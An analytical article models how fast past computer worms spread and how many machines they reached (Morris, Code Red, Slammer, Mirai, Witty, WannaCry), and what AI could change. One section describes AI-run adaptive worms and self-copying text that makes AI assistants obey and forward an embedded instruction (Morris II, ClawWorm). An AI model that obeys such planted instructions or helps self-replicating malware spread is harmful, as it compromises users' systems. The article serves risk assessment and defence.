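# How Fast AI-Written Computer Worms Could Spread: The Evidence from Past Outbreaks

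## What a computer worm is and what AI could change

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another, without an attacker having to break into each machine. Each copy can make more, so an outbreak can grow exponentially until it runs short of machines to infect or somebody stops it. The name comes from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which "tapeworms" live inside a computer network. Researchers at Xerox's PARC laboratory borrowed the name a few years later for harmless programs that spread useful work over many machines. Harmful worms reached the internet in 1988 and have since disrupted universities, hospitals, shipping companies and governments.

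AI has revived interest in worms. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that small AI models might be only months away from copying themselves from one internet-connected device to the next, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). A large outbreak of that sort would have no exact precedent, but past outbreaks left a good deal of data on how fast worms spread, how many machines they reach and what stops them. Some of that data applies to a worm that an AI wrote or runs, and how much depends on the kind of worm.

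### Flaws, exploits and patches

Security researchers separate worms from viruses. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that runs on its own and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and does nothing until that program runs. Popular usage has never followed this distinction. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, explained it in a footnote to its study of the 1988 outbreak but wrote "virus" throughout because that was the term the public used.

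Programs that spread by email are harder to classify. Many early ones spread only when people opened an attachment, and Halstead and Righetti count these as worms in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), Spafford considered ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in May 2000, closer to a Trojan horse (a harmful program that a user starts by mistake) because a person had to run it. The wider definition is more useful for studying speed because it lets us compare worms that are slowed by waiting for people to read their mail with worms that don't have to wait.

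Most worms get into machines through a flaw in software, though some rely on weak passwords or careless settings. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to take control of a machine. Finding flaws and writing exploits are separate jobs that take different skills. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw. The payload is the part of a worm that does what its author wants on each machine, such as encrypting files or wiping a disk. A worm without a payload can still cause trouble through the load it puts on machines and networks.

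A zero-day is a flaw the vendor doesn't know about, so there is no patch for owners to install. Once the vendor has known about the flaw for some number of days, it is called an n-day. The vendor then has to write a patch, and owners have to install it. The time between a flaw becoming known and most affected machines having the patch is called the patch window, and it can be long. In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw that already had a patch. Publishing a flaw also helps attackers find it. In April 2026, according to the security news site The Hacker News, the firm Sysdig saw attackers use one newly published flaw against decoy machines 9 hours and 41 minutes after its disclosure.

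### The Morris worm and the "ten percent"

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to disrupt the internet. It could infect only Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines running Berkeley's version of Unix, and it had no payload. It did harm by accident, because copies piled up on the same machines. Morris had built in a check for machines that already held a copy, but one copy in seven skipped the check and others acted on it late. Princeton's main computer crashed. A machine at the University of Utah normally had fewer than ten programs waiting to run at that time of night, but Spafford recorded about a hundred within an hour of infection.

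Keith Bostic at Berkeley posted a first fix just before six the next morning, about thirteen hours after the launch, but it was hard to distribute. The worm had overloaded the machines that carried email, and administrators had unplugged others to protect them. Spafford, at Purdue University, could not read Bostic's message until after eight because his machines were too busy running the worm. Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, posted an anonymous warning with correct instructions at 3:34 a.m., but it sat on a relay machine for 20 hours and took another six to reach MIT.

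The first patch also blocked only one of the ways the worm could get in. On Thursday afternoon, Purdue staff found that patched machines had been infected again. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than twelve hours that the patch was not enough, but the warning had not reached everyone else. Even so, according to GAO, most sites were clean after two days.

The usual figure for the worm's reach, 6,000 machines or 10 percent of the internet, goes back to a television interview. On the Thursday night, two of MIT's computing managers told a Boston camera crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts (computers attached to the network) and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's 2,000. The MIT team's account of the outbreak, Eichin and Rochlis's *With Microscope and Tweezers*, calls that infection rate "a pure guess". Some journalists explained that applying that rate to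 the whole internet would give 6,000 infected machines, but many others reported that at least 6,000 had been hit.

Later estimates were not much more certain. GAO qualified the 6,000 figure with "reportedly" and "up to". In 2003 Spafford gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000, citing "some estimates". Clifford Stoll, who surveyed the network himself, found about 2,000 infected machines within fifteen hours, which would be roughly 3 percent of the network. But Paul Flaherty of Stanford told a mailing list that week that the worm had infected most of his campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If Flaherty was right, Stanford alone would account for well over half of Stoll's total. Nobody has reconciled these numbers, and it is probably too late to do so.

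The denominator is also a problem. The 60,000 comes from a talk that Mark Lottor gave to internet engineers a few weeks earlier, and it includes every kind of host, most of which may have been immune. A more useful denominator is the vulnerable population, or N, which is the number of machines that have the weakness a given worm uses and that the worm can reach. Nobody knows N for 1988, so the famous percentage doesn't show what share of the vulnerable machines the worm infected. It might have infected a tenth of the internet and nearly all of the vulnerable machines, or a thirtieth of the internet and a modest share of them.

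Estimates of the cost were even less reliable, differing by a factor of 480. John McAfee of the Computer Virus Industry Association put the damage at $96 million, which a Cornell commission dismissed as self-serving. Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced* reports that most knowledgeable observers accepted Spafford's figure of $200,000.

### How researchers count infections

Researchers had better instruments for some later worms, including network telescopes, which are blocks of unused internet addresses that they monitor. Many of those worms looked for victims by trying addresses at random, so some of their attempts reached these blocks. There is no ordinary reason to contact an unused address, so a machine that does is probably infected and searching for victims.

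The older address system has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a telescope of 16.8 million addresses covers 1/256 of them. If a worm picks targets at random, with every address equally likely, an infected machine hits the telescope once every 256 attempts on average. The chance that it has gone unseen after k attempts is (255/256)^k, which is about 2 percent after 1,000 attempts. A machine making ten attempts a second reaches 1,000 in under two minutes, so the telescope gives a nearly complete and nearly live picture of the outbreak.

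All of this depends on the worm searching for targets at random. The Morris worm found most of its targets in lists stored on the machines it had infected, so a network telescope would have detected little of its spread. A telescope would also detect little of a worm spreading through a company's internal network, where an AI-run worm might do much of its spreading.

A second method works only on worms that make every infected machine contact a fixed web domain, to fetch instructions or to check something. If researchers register that domain before the worm's author does, or a court gives them control of it, they can log each machine that contacts it. The log may cover the whole infected population instead of a sample, but it misses machines that a firewall keeps from reaching the internet.

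Otherwise, researchers have to rely on victims' records, which are patchy and are the only evidence available for the 1988 outbreak. Spafford's chronology says the worm reached the RAND Corporation at 6:30 p.m., while Eichin and Rochlis repeat a report that it arrived at 9:00 p.m. or soon after. An error of two and a half hours is enough to make any estimate of the growth rate unreliable, because the worm crossed the country in one evening. Spafford warned that some of the times were inaccurate because clocks had drifted and machines had crashed.

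Another weakness of telescopes and domain logs is that they count addresses rather than machines. Many internet providers periodically give a home computer a new address. If the address changes daily, one computer that stays infected for a week is counted as seven. Offices and households cause the opposite error when they put dozens of machines behind a single shared address, which is counted as one. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The overcount also grows the longer the count runs, so an hourly or daily count is usually a safer guide than a total over several months, which can be many times the number of machines infected at any one moment.

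A machine that its owner cleans but does not patch can catch the worm again, and then the number of infections exceeds the number of machines. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center spent a Thursday morning in 1988 clearing computers that kept reinfecting one another. Counting attempts as infections would also add sites that the worm never infected. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts over twelve hours but had no susceptible machines.

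### Three things people call an "AI worm"

The phrase "AI-written computer worm" covers a worm with fixed code that AI helped to write, an adaptive worm that runs an AI model as it spreads, and text that copies itself between AI assistants.

A fixed-code worm does not change after release, so one written with AI's help spreads as it would if a person had written every line. Nearly all the old measurements of growth rates, reach, the effect of patches and the time people take to respond therefore still apply. Halstead and Righetti restrict their risk estimates to worms of this type. AI would make a difference before release, by supplying more exploits to more people. However, past worms used flaws that people happened to find. If AI finds zero-days in more widely used software, or several at once, N could be larger than the historical figures suggest.

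An adaptive worm chooses its approach to each machine. In the eNCA interview *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, who led the University of Toronto team that built a prototype in 2026, explained that older worms used a fixed set of flaws, so an owner who patched those flaws was safe. He said a worm that runs an AI model can look for any weakness in the machine it is attacking, including mistakes that no software update will fix, such as a reused password.

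That changes N most. Suppose a worm can use any of ten weaknesses, each present on 5 percent of machines. If the weaknesses were distributed independently, the share of machines with at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The real share would be lower, because neglected machines tend to have several weaknesses at once, but still well above 5 percent. Historical figures for reach mostly describe worms that used one flaw or a handful, so they are a poor guide to the reach of an adaptive worm.

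Speeds from past outbreaks, on the other hand, may overstate how fast an AI worm would spread. Firing a ready-made exploit takes a fraction of a second, whereas a model has to examine each target and work out what to try, and the Toronto prototype spent seven days on a test network of 33 machines. The model also needs hardware that can run it, which is why Anthropic's warning concerned small models. If a model fits on the smart televisions and appliances that CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) mentioned, the shortage of suitable hardware matters much less. The mathematics of growth still applies to AI worms, as does the record of defences that work whatever the flaw, such as isolating infected machines.

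Self-copying text differs from the other two cases because it attacks the AI itself rather than ordinary computers. An assistant reads a message that contains an instruction, obeys it, and includes the instruction in what it writes to others. The Hacker News describes two research demonstrations, Morris II among email assistants and ClawWorm among AI agents. The closest precedent is probably the email worm, which also spread through people's contacts and only as fast as someone dealt with the mail. An outbreak still requires each affected assistant to affect more than one other on average. Patching records are of little use here, because a company that runs the model behind millions of assistants might be able to block an instruction for all of them at once, which nobody could do for millions of separately owned computers.

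### Five premises

The fear of AI worms combines five claims. They can fail separately, and past outbreaks offer some evidence on each.

1. AI lets more people release worms. Halstead and Righetti put the number of highly capable cyber states at a few dozen at most and the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, both rough figures from a small survey. If AI gave the second group abilities that now belong mainly to the first, the pool of possible authors would grow several hundredfold or more. Some would have to want to use them, since, as Papernot pointed out, a human being still launches the worm.

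2. A worm outruns human response. This compares two quantities: how quickly the number of infected machines doubles, and the reaction time, meaning the time from the start of an outbreak until a countermeasure takes effect. The Morris worm was at Stanford about four hours after its launch on the other side of the country, nine hours before the first fix. Some defences now act without waiting for a person, so slow humans need not mean a slow response.

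3. A worm reaches a large share of machines. The ten percent of 1988 is no evidence for this, given where it came from. Any better figure has to specify the share of what, because a worm can infect almost all of a small N and leave the rest of the internet untouched.

4. The defences that held before would fail. Papernot's argument applies to patching a known list of flaws. It has much less force against measures that separate networks from each other. AI companies' own controls may not help, because a worm that runs a freely downloadable model on captured machines has no account for a company to suspend.

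5. Wide spread means large damage. The Morris worm disrupted most of the major research centres in the United States and, as far as GAO could tell, did no permanent damage. GAO added that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive. Reach limits how much harm a worm can do, and the payload decides how much of that harm happens.

A single worm may not satisfy all five. An adaptive worm has the best chance of getting past patches, but the time it spends analyzing each target gives defenders time to respond. A fixed-code worm can spread much faster, but it can infect only the machines that its author's exploits work on.

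## How fast worms have spread

In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 machines in fourteen hours. Eighteen months later, Slammer infected most of its at least 75,000 victims in about ten minutes. The same equation describes the early growth of both worms, and its infection rate accounts for most of the difference between them. Every real worm has eventually departed from the equation, usually because people intervened or the network filled up.

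### The growth equation

Let N be the vulnerable population and i the share of it that already holds the worm, so the number of infected machines is N × i. The infection rate, β, is the number of new infections that each infected machine causes per hour at the start, when nearly all its possible victims are still clean. Later on, some of the machines it finds already have a copy. If it finds them at random, a share i of its finds lead nowhere, and it causes only β(1 − i) new infections an hour. The whole infected population therefore adds N × i × β(1 − i) machines an hour. Dividing by N gives the growth of the infected share:

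di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The left side is how fast the infected share rises. On the right, i represents the machines spreading the worm and 1 − i represents those it can still infect. This is the logistic equation, which epidemiologists had long used for diseases. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) applied it to Code Red.

While i is tiny, 1 − i is almost exactly 1 and growth is exponential. After t hours the number of infected machines has grown by a factor of e^(βt), so it doubles every ln 2/β hours, or about 0.69/β. The number rises fastest when half the machines are infected, where i(1 − i) reaches its maximum of 1/4. As i approaches 1, the worm runs out of clean machines and growth fades, which is called saturation. Plotted over time, i follows an S-shaped curve whose upper half is the lower half rotated 180 degrees.

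The equation also shows how long each stage takes. In its solution, ln(i/(1 − i)), the logarithm of the ratio of infected to clean machines, rises by β every hour. An outbreak that begins with one machine starts at a ratio of 1 to N − 1, whose logarithm is very nearly −ln N. At the halfway point the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so reaching half the vulnerable population takes about (ln N)/β hours. Going from 10 percent to 90 percent raises the ratio from 1/9 to 9, which takes (2 ln 9)/β, or about 4.4/β, hours.

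N appears here only as a logarithm, so with β held fixed, doubling the vulnerable population adds just one doubling time to the worm's spread. But when a worm tries addresses at random, β depends on N. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior Through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) gives the infection rate as attempts per unit of time multiplied by the vulnerable share of all addresses. If twice as many machines have the flaw, each attempt is twice as likely to hit one, and β doubles. A flaw in common software therefore gives a worm more victims and lets it reach them sooner.

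This holds only under conditions that real networks meet for a while. Every infected machine has to be equally good at finding victims and equally likely to reach any of them, and N has to stay fixed. Staniford and colleagues knowingly left out patching during the outbreak, computers that people switch off at night, and spread inside private networks. Failing just one condition can change how a worm spreads, as an early version of Code Red showed. Because of a programming error, all its copies worked through the same addresses, so new copies added little and the number of infections grew linearly instead of exponentially.

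The equation also leaves out luck. Rohloff and Basar point out that worms with similar properties can spread at different overall rates because the search for victims is random. Luck matters mostly at the beginning. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, simulated 100 outbreaks among a million machines, with ten infected at the start, and the widest gap between runs was 0.227 percent of the population. Luck can make more difference when an outbreak starts from a single machine, because a slow first hour delays all the later spread.

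### Code Red

Code Red infected web servers running Microsoft software. Its widespread version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July 2001 and stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, used a network telescope to count more than 359,000 infected addresses that day.

Staniford and colleagues estimated the infection rate from a different source, the hourly number of infection attempts that reached the Chemical Abstracts Service. They preferred this to counting the distinct addresses the attempts came from, because a given infected machine may take some time to try a small network, so the address count at one site lags behind the outbreak. The number of attempts rises in step with the number of infected machines. Their best fit was a β of 1.8 per hour.

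In *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, Shakkottai and Srikant combine the population of 360,000 with the growth rate of 1.8 per hour. Dividing the natural logarithm of 360,000, which is 12.8, by 1.8 gives about 7.1 hours to infect half the population. Growing from 10 to 90 percent infected takes 4.4/1.8, or about 2.4 hours.

So the worm would have taken almost six hours to infect the first tenth of its victims. The formula gives about 1,300 infected machines four hours after the launch, less than half a percent of the total, and the worm could reasonably have been mistaken for a minor incident at that point. The formula puts the total at half of all victims three hours later.

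The record agrees fairly well with the equation. The fitted curve has its midpoint at about 16:54 UTC, 6.9 hours after the telescope's operators first saw the new version. At the midpoint the equation implies a peak of βN/4 new infections an hour, or 2,700 a minute. Moore and colleagues measured a peak of just over 2,000 a minute. The true peak may have been higher, because at 16:30 a campus router began blocking the worm's traffic before it reached their main monitor, and they had to rely on sampled records after that.

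We can also estimate β from how the worm worked. According to Zou and colleagues, each copy tried 99 addresses at a time and waited up to 21 seconds for each to answer. If every attempt took the full 21 seconds, each copy would make 4.7 attempts a second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, β would be 1.4 infections an hour, or somewhat more because some attempts ended early. However, Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11 probes a second from each machine, which would make β about 3.3. Repeated packets to the same unresponsive address might explain the difference, but that is a guess.

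After the midpoint the curve fits less well. The number of attempts fell during the last hours before midnight, but under the logistic equation it can only level off. Zou and colleagues attribute the fall to people cleaning, patching or disconnecting machines, and to the flood of attempts overloading some routers. More than 150,000 of about 350,000 infected machines had stopped making attempts before the worm shut itself off. With both effects in their model, the worm had infected only about 60 percent of the vulnerable machines online by 19:00 UTC, when Staniford and colleagues thought it was close to saturation. I would not rely on the 60 percent figure, because Zou and colleagues assumed a population of a million and chose the model's parameters to match the data. But the drop in attempts was observed directly, and it is enough to show that the simple curve overstates the later stages.

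Code Red started spreading again on 1 August with the same code but a β of 0.7, so the doubling time had grown from 23 minutes to about an hour. If β is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, that number had fallen by roughly 60 percent since July. The telescope counts suggest a much smaller drop, from 359,000 addresses on the first day of the July outbreak to about 275,000 on the first day of the August one. Daily address counts can be too high, for reasons already given, and filters installed since July could have lowered β without reducing the number of vulnerable machines. Either way, the second outbreak was slower because of what defenders had done since the first.

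### Why some sources say 37 minutes

A β of 1.8 per hour means a doubling time of 0.69/1.8 hours, or 23 minutes, but the figure in later papers is 37 minutes. A small part of the difference comes from the data. Moore and colleagues matched their own telescope count with a β of 1.6, which gives 26 minutes.

The rest looks like a matter of definition. An infected machine takes an average of 37.5 minutes (60 divided by 1.6) to cause one new infection. In that time, the number of infected machines grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, because newly infected machines start infecting others straight away. The 37.5 minutes is easily mistaken for the doubling time because each original machine has by then caused one new infection on average.

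*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives the 37-minute figure, and its figures for Slammer follow the same pattern. It equates 7 infections per machine per minute with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, which is close to 60 divided by 7, or 8.6. The standard formula, ln 2 divided by β, gives 5.9 seconds for that rate. The difference doesn't change the ranking of the two worms, but it matters when someone compares doubling times from different papers or uses 37 minutes in a formula that expects ln 2 divided by β.

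### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading among machines running Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore and colleagues estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. The worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and considered that a minimum, because flaws in the worm's random number generator hid some copies from their monitors.

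Slammer was the first worm to spread as fast as Staniford and colleagues had forecast five months earlier, when they said a worm could infect most vulnerable machines in a few minutes to an hour.

Slammer used basically the same method as Code Red but spread much faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies, while Slammer didn't need any and could send infection attempts as fast as a machine's connection would carry them. Early in the outbreak, an infected machine averaged about 4,000 attempts a second, and the fastest one the researchers saw made 26,000.

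Those attempt rates provide a check on the doubling time but don't settle it. At 4,000 attempts a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, β would be about 4.2 per minute and the worm would double every 10 seconds. With 88,000 vulnerable machines, it would double every 8.5 seconds. With 125,000, β would be 7 per minute and the worm would double about every 6 seconds. Both larger populations are possible because 75,000 is a minimum, so the evidence only narrows the doubling time to about six to ten seconds.

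If Slammer had kept to the simple curve, it would have infected 90 percent of 75,000 machines in under three minutes, whether we assume that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds or that each infected machine initially infected 7 others a minute. It followed the curve closely at first, but the number of infection attempts then levelled off abruptly because the worm had filled the links it was using and some networks had failed under the load. New copies shared the crowded connections with old ones, so they added few attempts to the total.

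At the published starting rate of 4,000 attempts a second each, 75,000 machines would have made 300 million attempts a second. The worm peaked at a little over 55 million, less than a fifth of that, after about three minutes.

A constant β can describe Slammer's first minute or its whole course, but not both. Shakkottai and Srikant calculate that a worm like Slammer would take about eight minutes to spread, but they set β at 1.5 per minute, less than a quarter of the measured starting rate. The ten-minute figure for Slammer is an upper limit. Moore and colleagues thought most of the infections happened in the first few minutes, but a fault interrupted their best data set after 2 minutes and 40 seconds, and they could not say exactly when each machine was infected.

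### Mirai

Mirai, which spread from August 2016, took over cameras, video recorders and home routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, calls it "worm-like" because infected devices looked for new victims but a separate program under the attackers' control installed the copies. The paper gives Mirai's doubling time as 75 minutes in one passage and 76 in another, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red and 9 for Blaster, a worm from 2003.

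I doubt that the 75-minute doubling time is a growth rate in the equation's sense. The same study reports 834 devices searching for victims within the first minute, 11,000 infected after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The number doubled about every two and a half minutes between the first minute and the tenth, and about every eight hours after that. Growth from one device to 64,500 is almost exactly 16 doublings, and 20 hours divided by 16 is 75 minutes. If the figure was calculated this way, it is an average over a short burst and a long slow stretch, and doesn't match the growth rate in either.

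The attackers presumably had many devices ready at the start, because a worm that started from one camera could not have had 834 devices at work within a minute and then taken 20 hours to reach 64,500.

Antonakakis and colleagues suggest several reasons for the slow growth afterwards: the devices had little computing power and poor connections, the worm had to guess passwords from a short list, and the attackers' own installation servers may have been a bottleneck. They estimated that most infected devices sent less than 250 bytes a second while searching, compared with about 1.5 million for Slammer. They think the Mirai figure is too low, because devices sometimes stopped searching to do other work, but that could hardly explain a difference of several thousand times.

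### WannaCry's numbers don't fit together

WannaCry encrypted files on Windows computers in May 2017 and demanded a ransom. The number of infected machines is sometimes said to have doubled every 1.2 hours, and sometimes to have reached 230,000 in about seven hours. Both figures can't be right if the outbreak started from one machine and kept doubling at a constant rate.

Growing from one infected machine to 230,000 takes 17.8 doublings. At 1.2 hours each, that is about 21 hours, or longer if the spread slowed as the worm ran out of machines to infect. In seven hours, the worm would have doubled not quite six times, going from one machine to 57. To reach 230,000 in that time, it would have had to double every 24 minutes, which is about Code Red's pace.

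The gap would close if enough machines were infected at the start. The formula in Zhou and colleagues allows any starting number, and with a 1.2-hour doubling time WannaCry would have needed about 4,000. That is possible, but someone would probably have noticed that many infected machines beforehand.

The 1.2-hour figure may also come from late in the outbreak, when growth had already slowed. The apparent doubling time gets longer towards the top of an S-shaped curve, so a figure taken from the second half of an outbreak will understate how fast it began. Mixing up the two definitions of doubling time is not enough of an explanation, because if 1.2 hours were the time per infection, the true doubling time would be 50 minutes and the outbreak would still need about 15 hours.

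Local networks could have contributed too. WannaCry tried both random internet addresses and machines on the same local network. Once inside a large organisation, it could have infected hundreds of computers quickly, while someone watching only the internet would have seen slower spread. Using a single β is a weakness here because it averages over two very different kinds of spread.

I think the most likely explanation is that the infection count and the seven hours cover different periods. Seven hours may be how long the worm ran before a researcher set off its built-in kill switch, and the 230,000 infections may have built up over a longer time. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) cites a total of more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, but that total doesn't show when each one was infected.

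Their own measurements come from 15 laboratory records of WannaCry traffic from a vulnerable version of Windows. The gaps between one machine's attempts to spread the worm varied far more than they would in a steady random process. An infected machine would stop for a while and then resume, and a model with a "dormant" state fitted the records better than the standard models. Pauses slow a worm down, so they can't explain a count that arrived too early. Until someone publishes an hourly count of the outbreak, it seems safer to treat WannaCry's growth rate as unknown.

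### Worms that wait for people

The logistic equation does not suit email worms. Zou and colleagues note that worms such as Melissa and ILOVEYOU spread through people's address books and could not reach an arbitrary machine directly. There is no doubling time for them as reliable as Code Red's.

Rough arithmetic still gives a sense of how fast an email worm can spread. Suppose each infected computer leads to ten more, and recipients take two hours to open the message. The outbreak then grows tenfold every two hours, or doubles every 36 minutes. If the message arrives overnight and people take eight hours to open it, the doubling time is 2.4 hours. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that an email worm can spread as fast as Code Red even though every step waits for a person, because one opened message can send the worm to a whole address book.

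The real pattern would be less regular. The few people who open their mail within minutes would start the next round early, so the outbreak would grow faster than the average delay suggests. But colleagues have many contacts in common, so the worm would soon be sending many messages to people who had already received one.

### The measurements side by side

| Worm | Doubling time | Reach over time | Main limit on speed | Source |
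|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 23 to 26 minutes (often given as 37) | 359,000 addresses in under 14 hours | Waiting for replies | Staniford and colleagues; Moore and colleagues |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 8.5 seconds as published; 5.9 if β was 7 per minute | Over 90% of at least 75,000 machines within 10 minutes | Network capacity | Moore and colleagues |
| Mirai, August 2016 | 75 to 76 minutes, probably an average over 20 hours | 11,000 devices in 10 minutes; 64,500 in 20 hours | Weak devices, password guessing, perhaps the attackers' servers | Antonakakis and colleagues |
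| WannaCry, May 2017 | Unknown; the 1.2 hours sometimes given conflicts with the count | More than 200,000 computers in total | Uncertain; uneven pauses in laboratory tests | Chernikova and colleagues, for the total and the pauses |
| ILOVEYOU, May 2000 (email) | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | People opening messages | Zou and colleagues, for the mechanism only |

Only the Code Red and Slammer rows are based on detailed measurements of early growth. Both worms tried addresses at random, so the table may represent easily measured worms better than worms in general.

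### What sets the speed, and what AI could change

For a worm that searches on its own, β is the number of attempts per hour multiplied by the share that succeed. Most of the difference in speed between Code Red and Slammer comes from how long each attempt took. An AI could write an efficient fixed-code worm, but it would have little room to improve on the fastest past worms, since Slammer was already sending attempts as fast as its victims' connections allowed in 2003. (Witty, a year later, sent data about twice as fast.) AI would make more difference if it let unskilled authors produce worms that run as well as the best old ones. Many past worms, including the first version of Code Red, were slow because their authors made mistakes. An AI reviewing Code Red's code might well have caught the error.

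A worm's author cannot control the capacity of the network. Connections have become much faster since 2003, which raises the maximum speed at which any worm can spread, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A worm that fills the available links will still slow itself down, as Slammer did.

People both spread worms and stop them. Email worms need people to open messages, and AI could write more convincing ones in more languages, so that a larger share of recipients open them. But AI can't make people check their mail more often, so the delay at each step would stay about the same. During the fourteen hours Code Red was spreading, defenders had time to clean or disconnect many machines. Many sites were filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

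AI could matter most by raising the share of attempts that succeed, because any flaw it finds in widely used software raises both this share and N. Suppose Code Red had used a flaw ten times as common, all else equal. Its β would have been 18 per hour instead of 1.8, and it would have infected half of 3.6 million machines in about 50 minutes, compared with seven hours for half of 360,000. A worm carrying several exploits would gain in a similar way, though trying each one would take extra time. The realistic gain depends on how many machines share a weakness and how many of those a worm can reach.

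## How many machines worms have reached

A worm's doubling time is a poor guide to how many machines it will reach, because a fast worm can run out of machines to infect early while a slow one can keep finding more for days. In March 2004 the Witty worm infected nearly every machine it could within 45 minutes, but the total was only about 12,000. ILOVEYOU spread more slowly because it depended on people opening their email, yet the usual estimate is that it reached 50 million machines.

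### Which machines count as vulnerable

The vulnerable population, N, includes only machines that have the weakness, are switched on, and can be reached from at least one infected machine. Many published percentages have the wrong denominator because it was counted without applying one or two of these conditions.

Suppose a million computers run a flawed program and half of them have the patch. Firewalls shield nine in ten of the rest, and a tenth of those still exposed are switched off. N is then 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 45,000. If a worm infects them all, a headline could report its reach as 100 percent of N, 4.5 percent of the computers with the program, or about 0.002 percent of the world's computers, based on Halstead and Righetti's rough total of two billion.

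N also changes during an outbreak. Witty started on a Friday evening in the United States, and hundreds more victims appeared on Saturday morning as people turned their computers on. The number of machines a worm can reach may also change more abruptly. A firewall may shield a thousand office computers from the internet, but if the worm gets into one of them, it can attack the other 999 from inside the firewall.

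### Witty

Witty attacked firewall software from Internet Security Systems, so every machine it infected was running a security product. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) dates its start to about 8:45 p.m. Pacific time on 19 March, one day after the company announced the flaw and offered a fix. The worm gradually overwrote the hard disks of infected machines, and half of those machines were inactive within twelve hours.

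Shannon and Moore used a network telescope to estimate that Witty infected 12,000 machines at most. The Finnish security company F-Secure thought this was low, because some machines crashed before they had sent much traffic and others were hidden behind a second firewall. There were also unconfirmed reports of large outbreaks inside companies. A flaw in the worm's random number generator may have limited its reach. The flaw seems to have spared a tenth of the internet, according to *Witty Worm Kick-Start Methods Revealed*, a post by voixderaison on the forum Slashdot.

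The growth equation fits Witty well. At the peak, an infected machine made about 970 attempts a second on average. With 12,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, β is 0.16 per minute and the doubling time is a little over four minutes. The telescope recorded 160 infected machines after 30 seconds. Starting from that number, the equation predicts that infecting 90 percent of the targets would take about 40 minutes. The observed number of active machines levelled off after about 45 minutes.

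The reason so many machines were active at the start of the Witty outbreak is disputed. Shannon and Moore concluded that the worm's author had either prepared a list of targets or taken over machines beforehand. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) points instead to monitoring systems on US military networks, which were easier to hit because each watched many addresses. Either way, the head start saved only about half an hour. Starting from a single machine, Witty would have needed roughly 58 minutes to infect half its victims instead of 27.

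By the same arithmetic, Slammer's β was about 26 times Witty's, because its copies made four times as many attempts and had six times as many machines to find. Witty's small N slowed it down, but not nearly enough for people to step in.

Email worms show the opposite combination, though the evidence is poor. Halstead and Righetti take the 50 million for ILOVEYOU from a Forbes article published twenty years after the outbreak, and "tens of millions" for SoBig, a 2003 email worm, from another press article. Neither figure is backed by a published count. But even if the ILOVEYOU figure is ten times too high, the worm reached 400 times as many machines as Witty. Its N was large because it needed a common email program and a willing reader, and firewalls let email through.

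### WannaCry and the missing 400 million

WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines in 2017, equal to 0.06 percent of the roughly 400 million computers then running Windows 8 or an earlier version.

Both numbers are unreliable. Microsoft reported that the worm's code worked only on unpatched copies of Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and earlier systems, so the total shouldn't include Windows 8 computers. There is also little reason to include Windows XP. BetaNews' *It's Windows 7 -- not Windows XP -- that's to blame* reports that the security company Kaspersky found Windows 7 on 98 percent of victims and XP on less than 0.1 percent, although XP still had 7 percent of the market. But the same article puts Windows 7's market share at 48.5 percent. If there were 1.5 billion Windows users, as one 2016 estimate put it, Windows 7 alone would account for around 700 million.

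Armis' *WannaCry Two Years Later* (2019) reports a separate estimate of about 240,000, based on attacks on decoy machines, which is close to the 230,000 figure. Neither is a complete count. The best record is the log of the web domain that worked as the worm's kill switch, but it began only when a researcher registered the domain and stopped the damage, so it doesn't cover the hours when the damage happened.

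Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand machines before one of the company's researchers activated the kill switch by registering a domain, and that the worm then infected another two to three million without encrypting their files. The domain's log for the first two weeks showed 727,000 IP addresses. Many of them made hundreds or thousands of contacts a day, which suggests that large numbers of machines were sharing them.

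WannaCry may have missed the rest because they were patched, because it could not reach them, or because it was interrupted early. The 2020 Cambridge Judge Business School report on a ransomware scenario attributes the gap to patching, and treats the roughly 0.1 percent of machines that WannaCry hit as all the unpatched ones. That can't be right if the worm got into millions more over the next two weeks.

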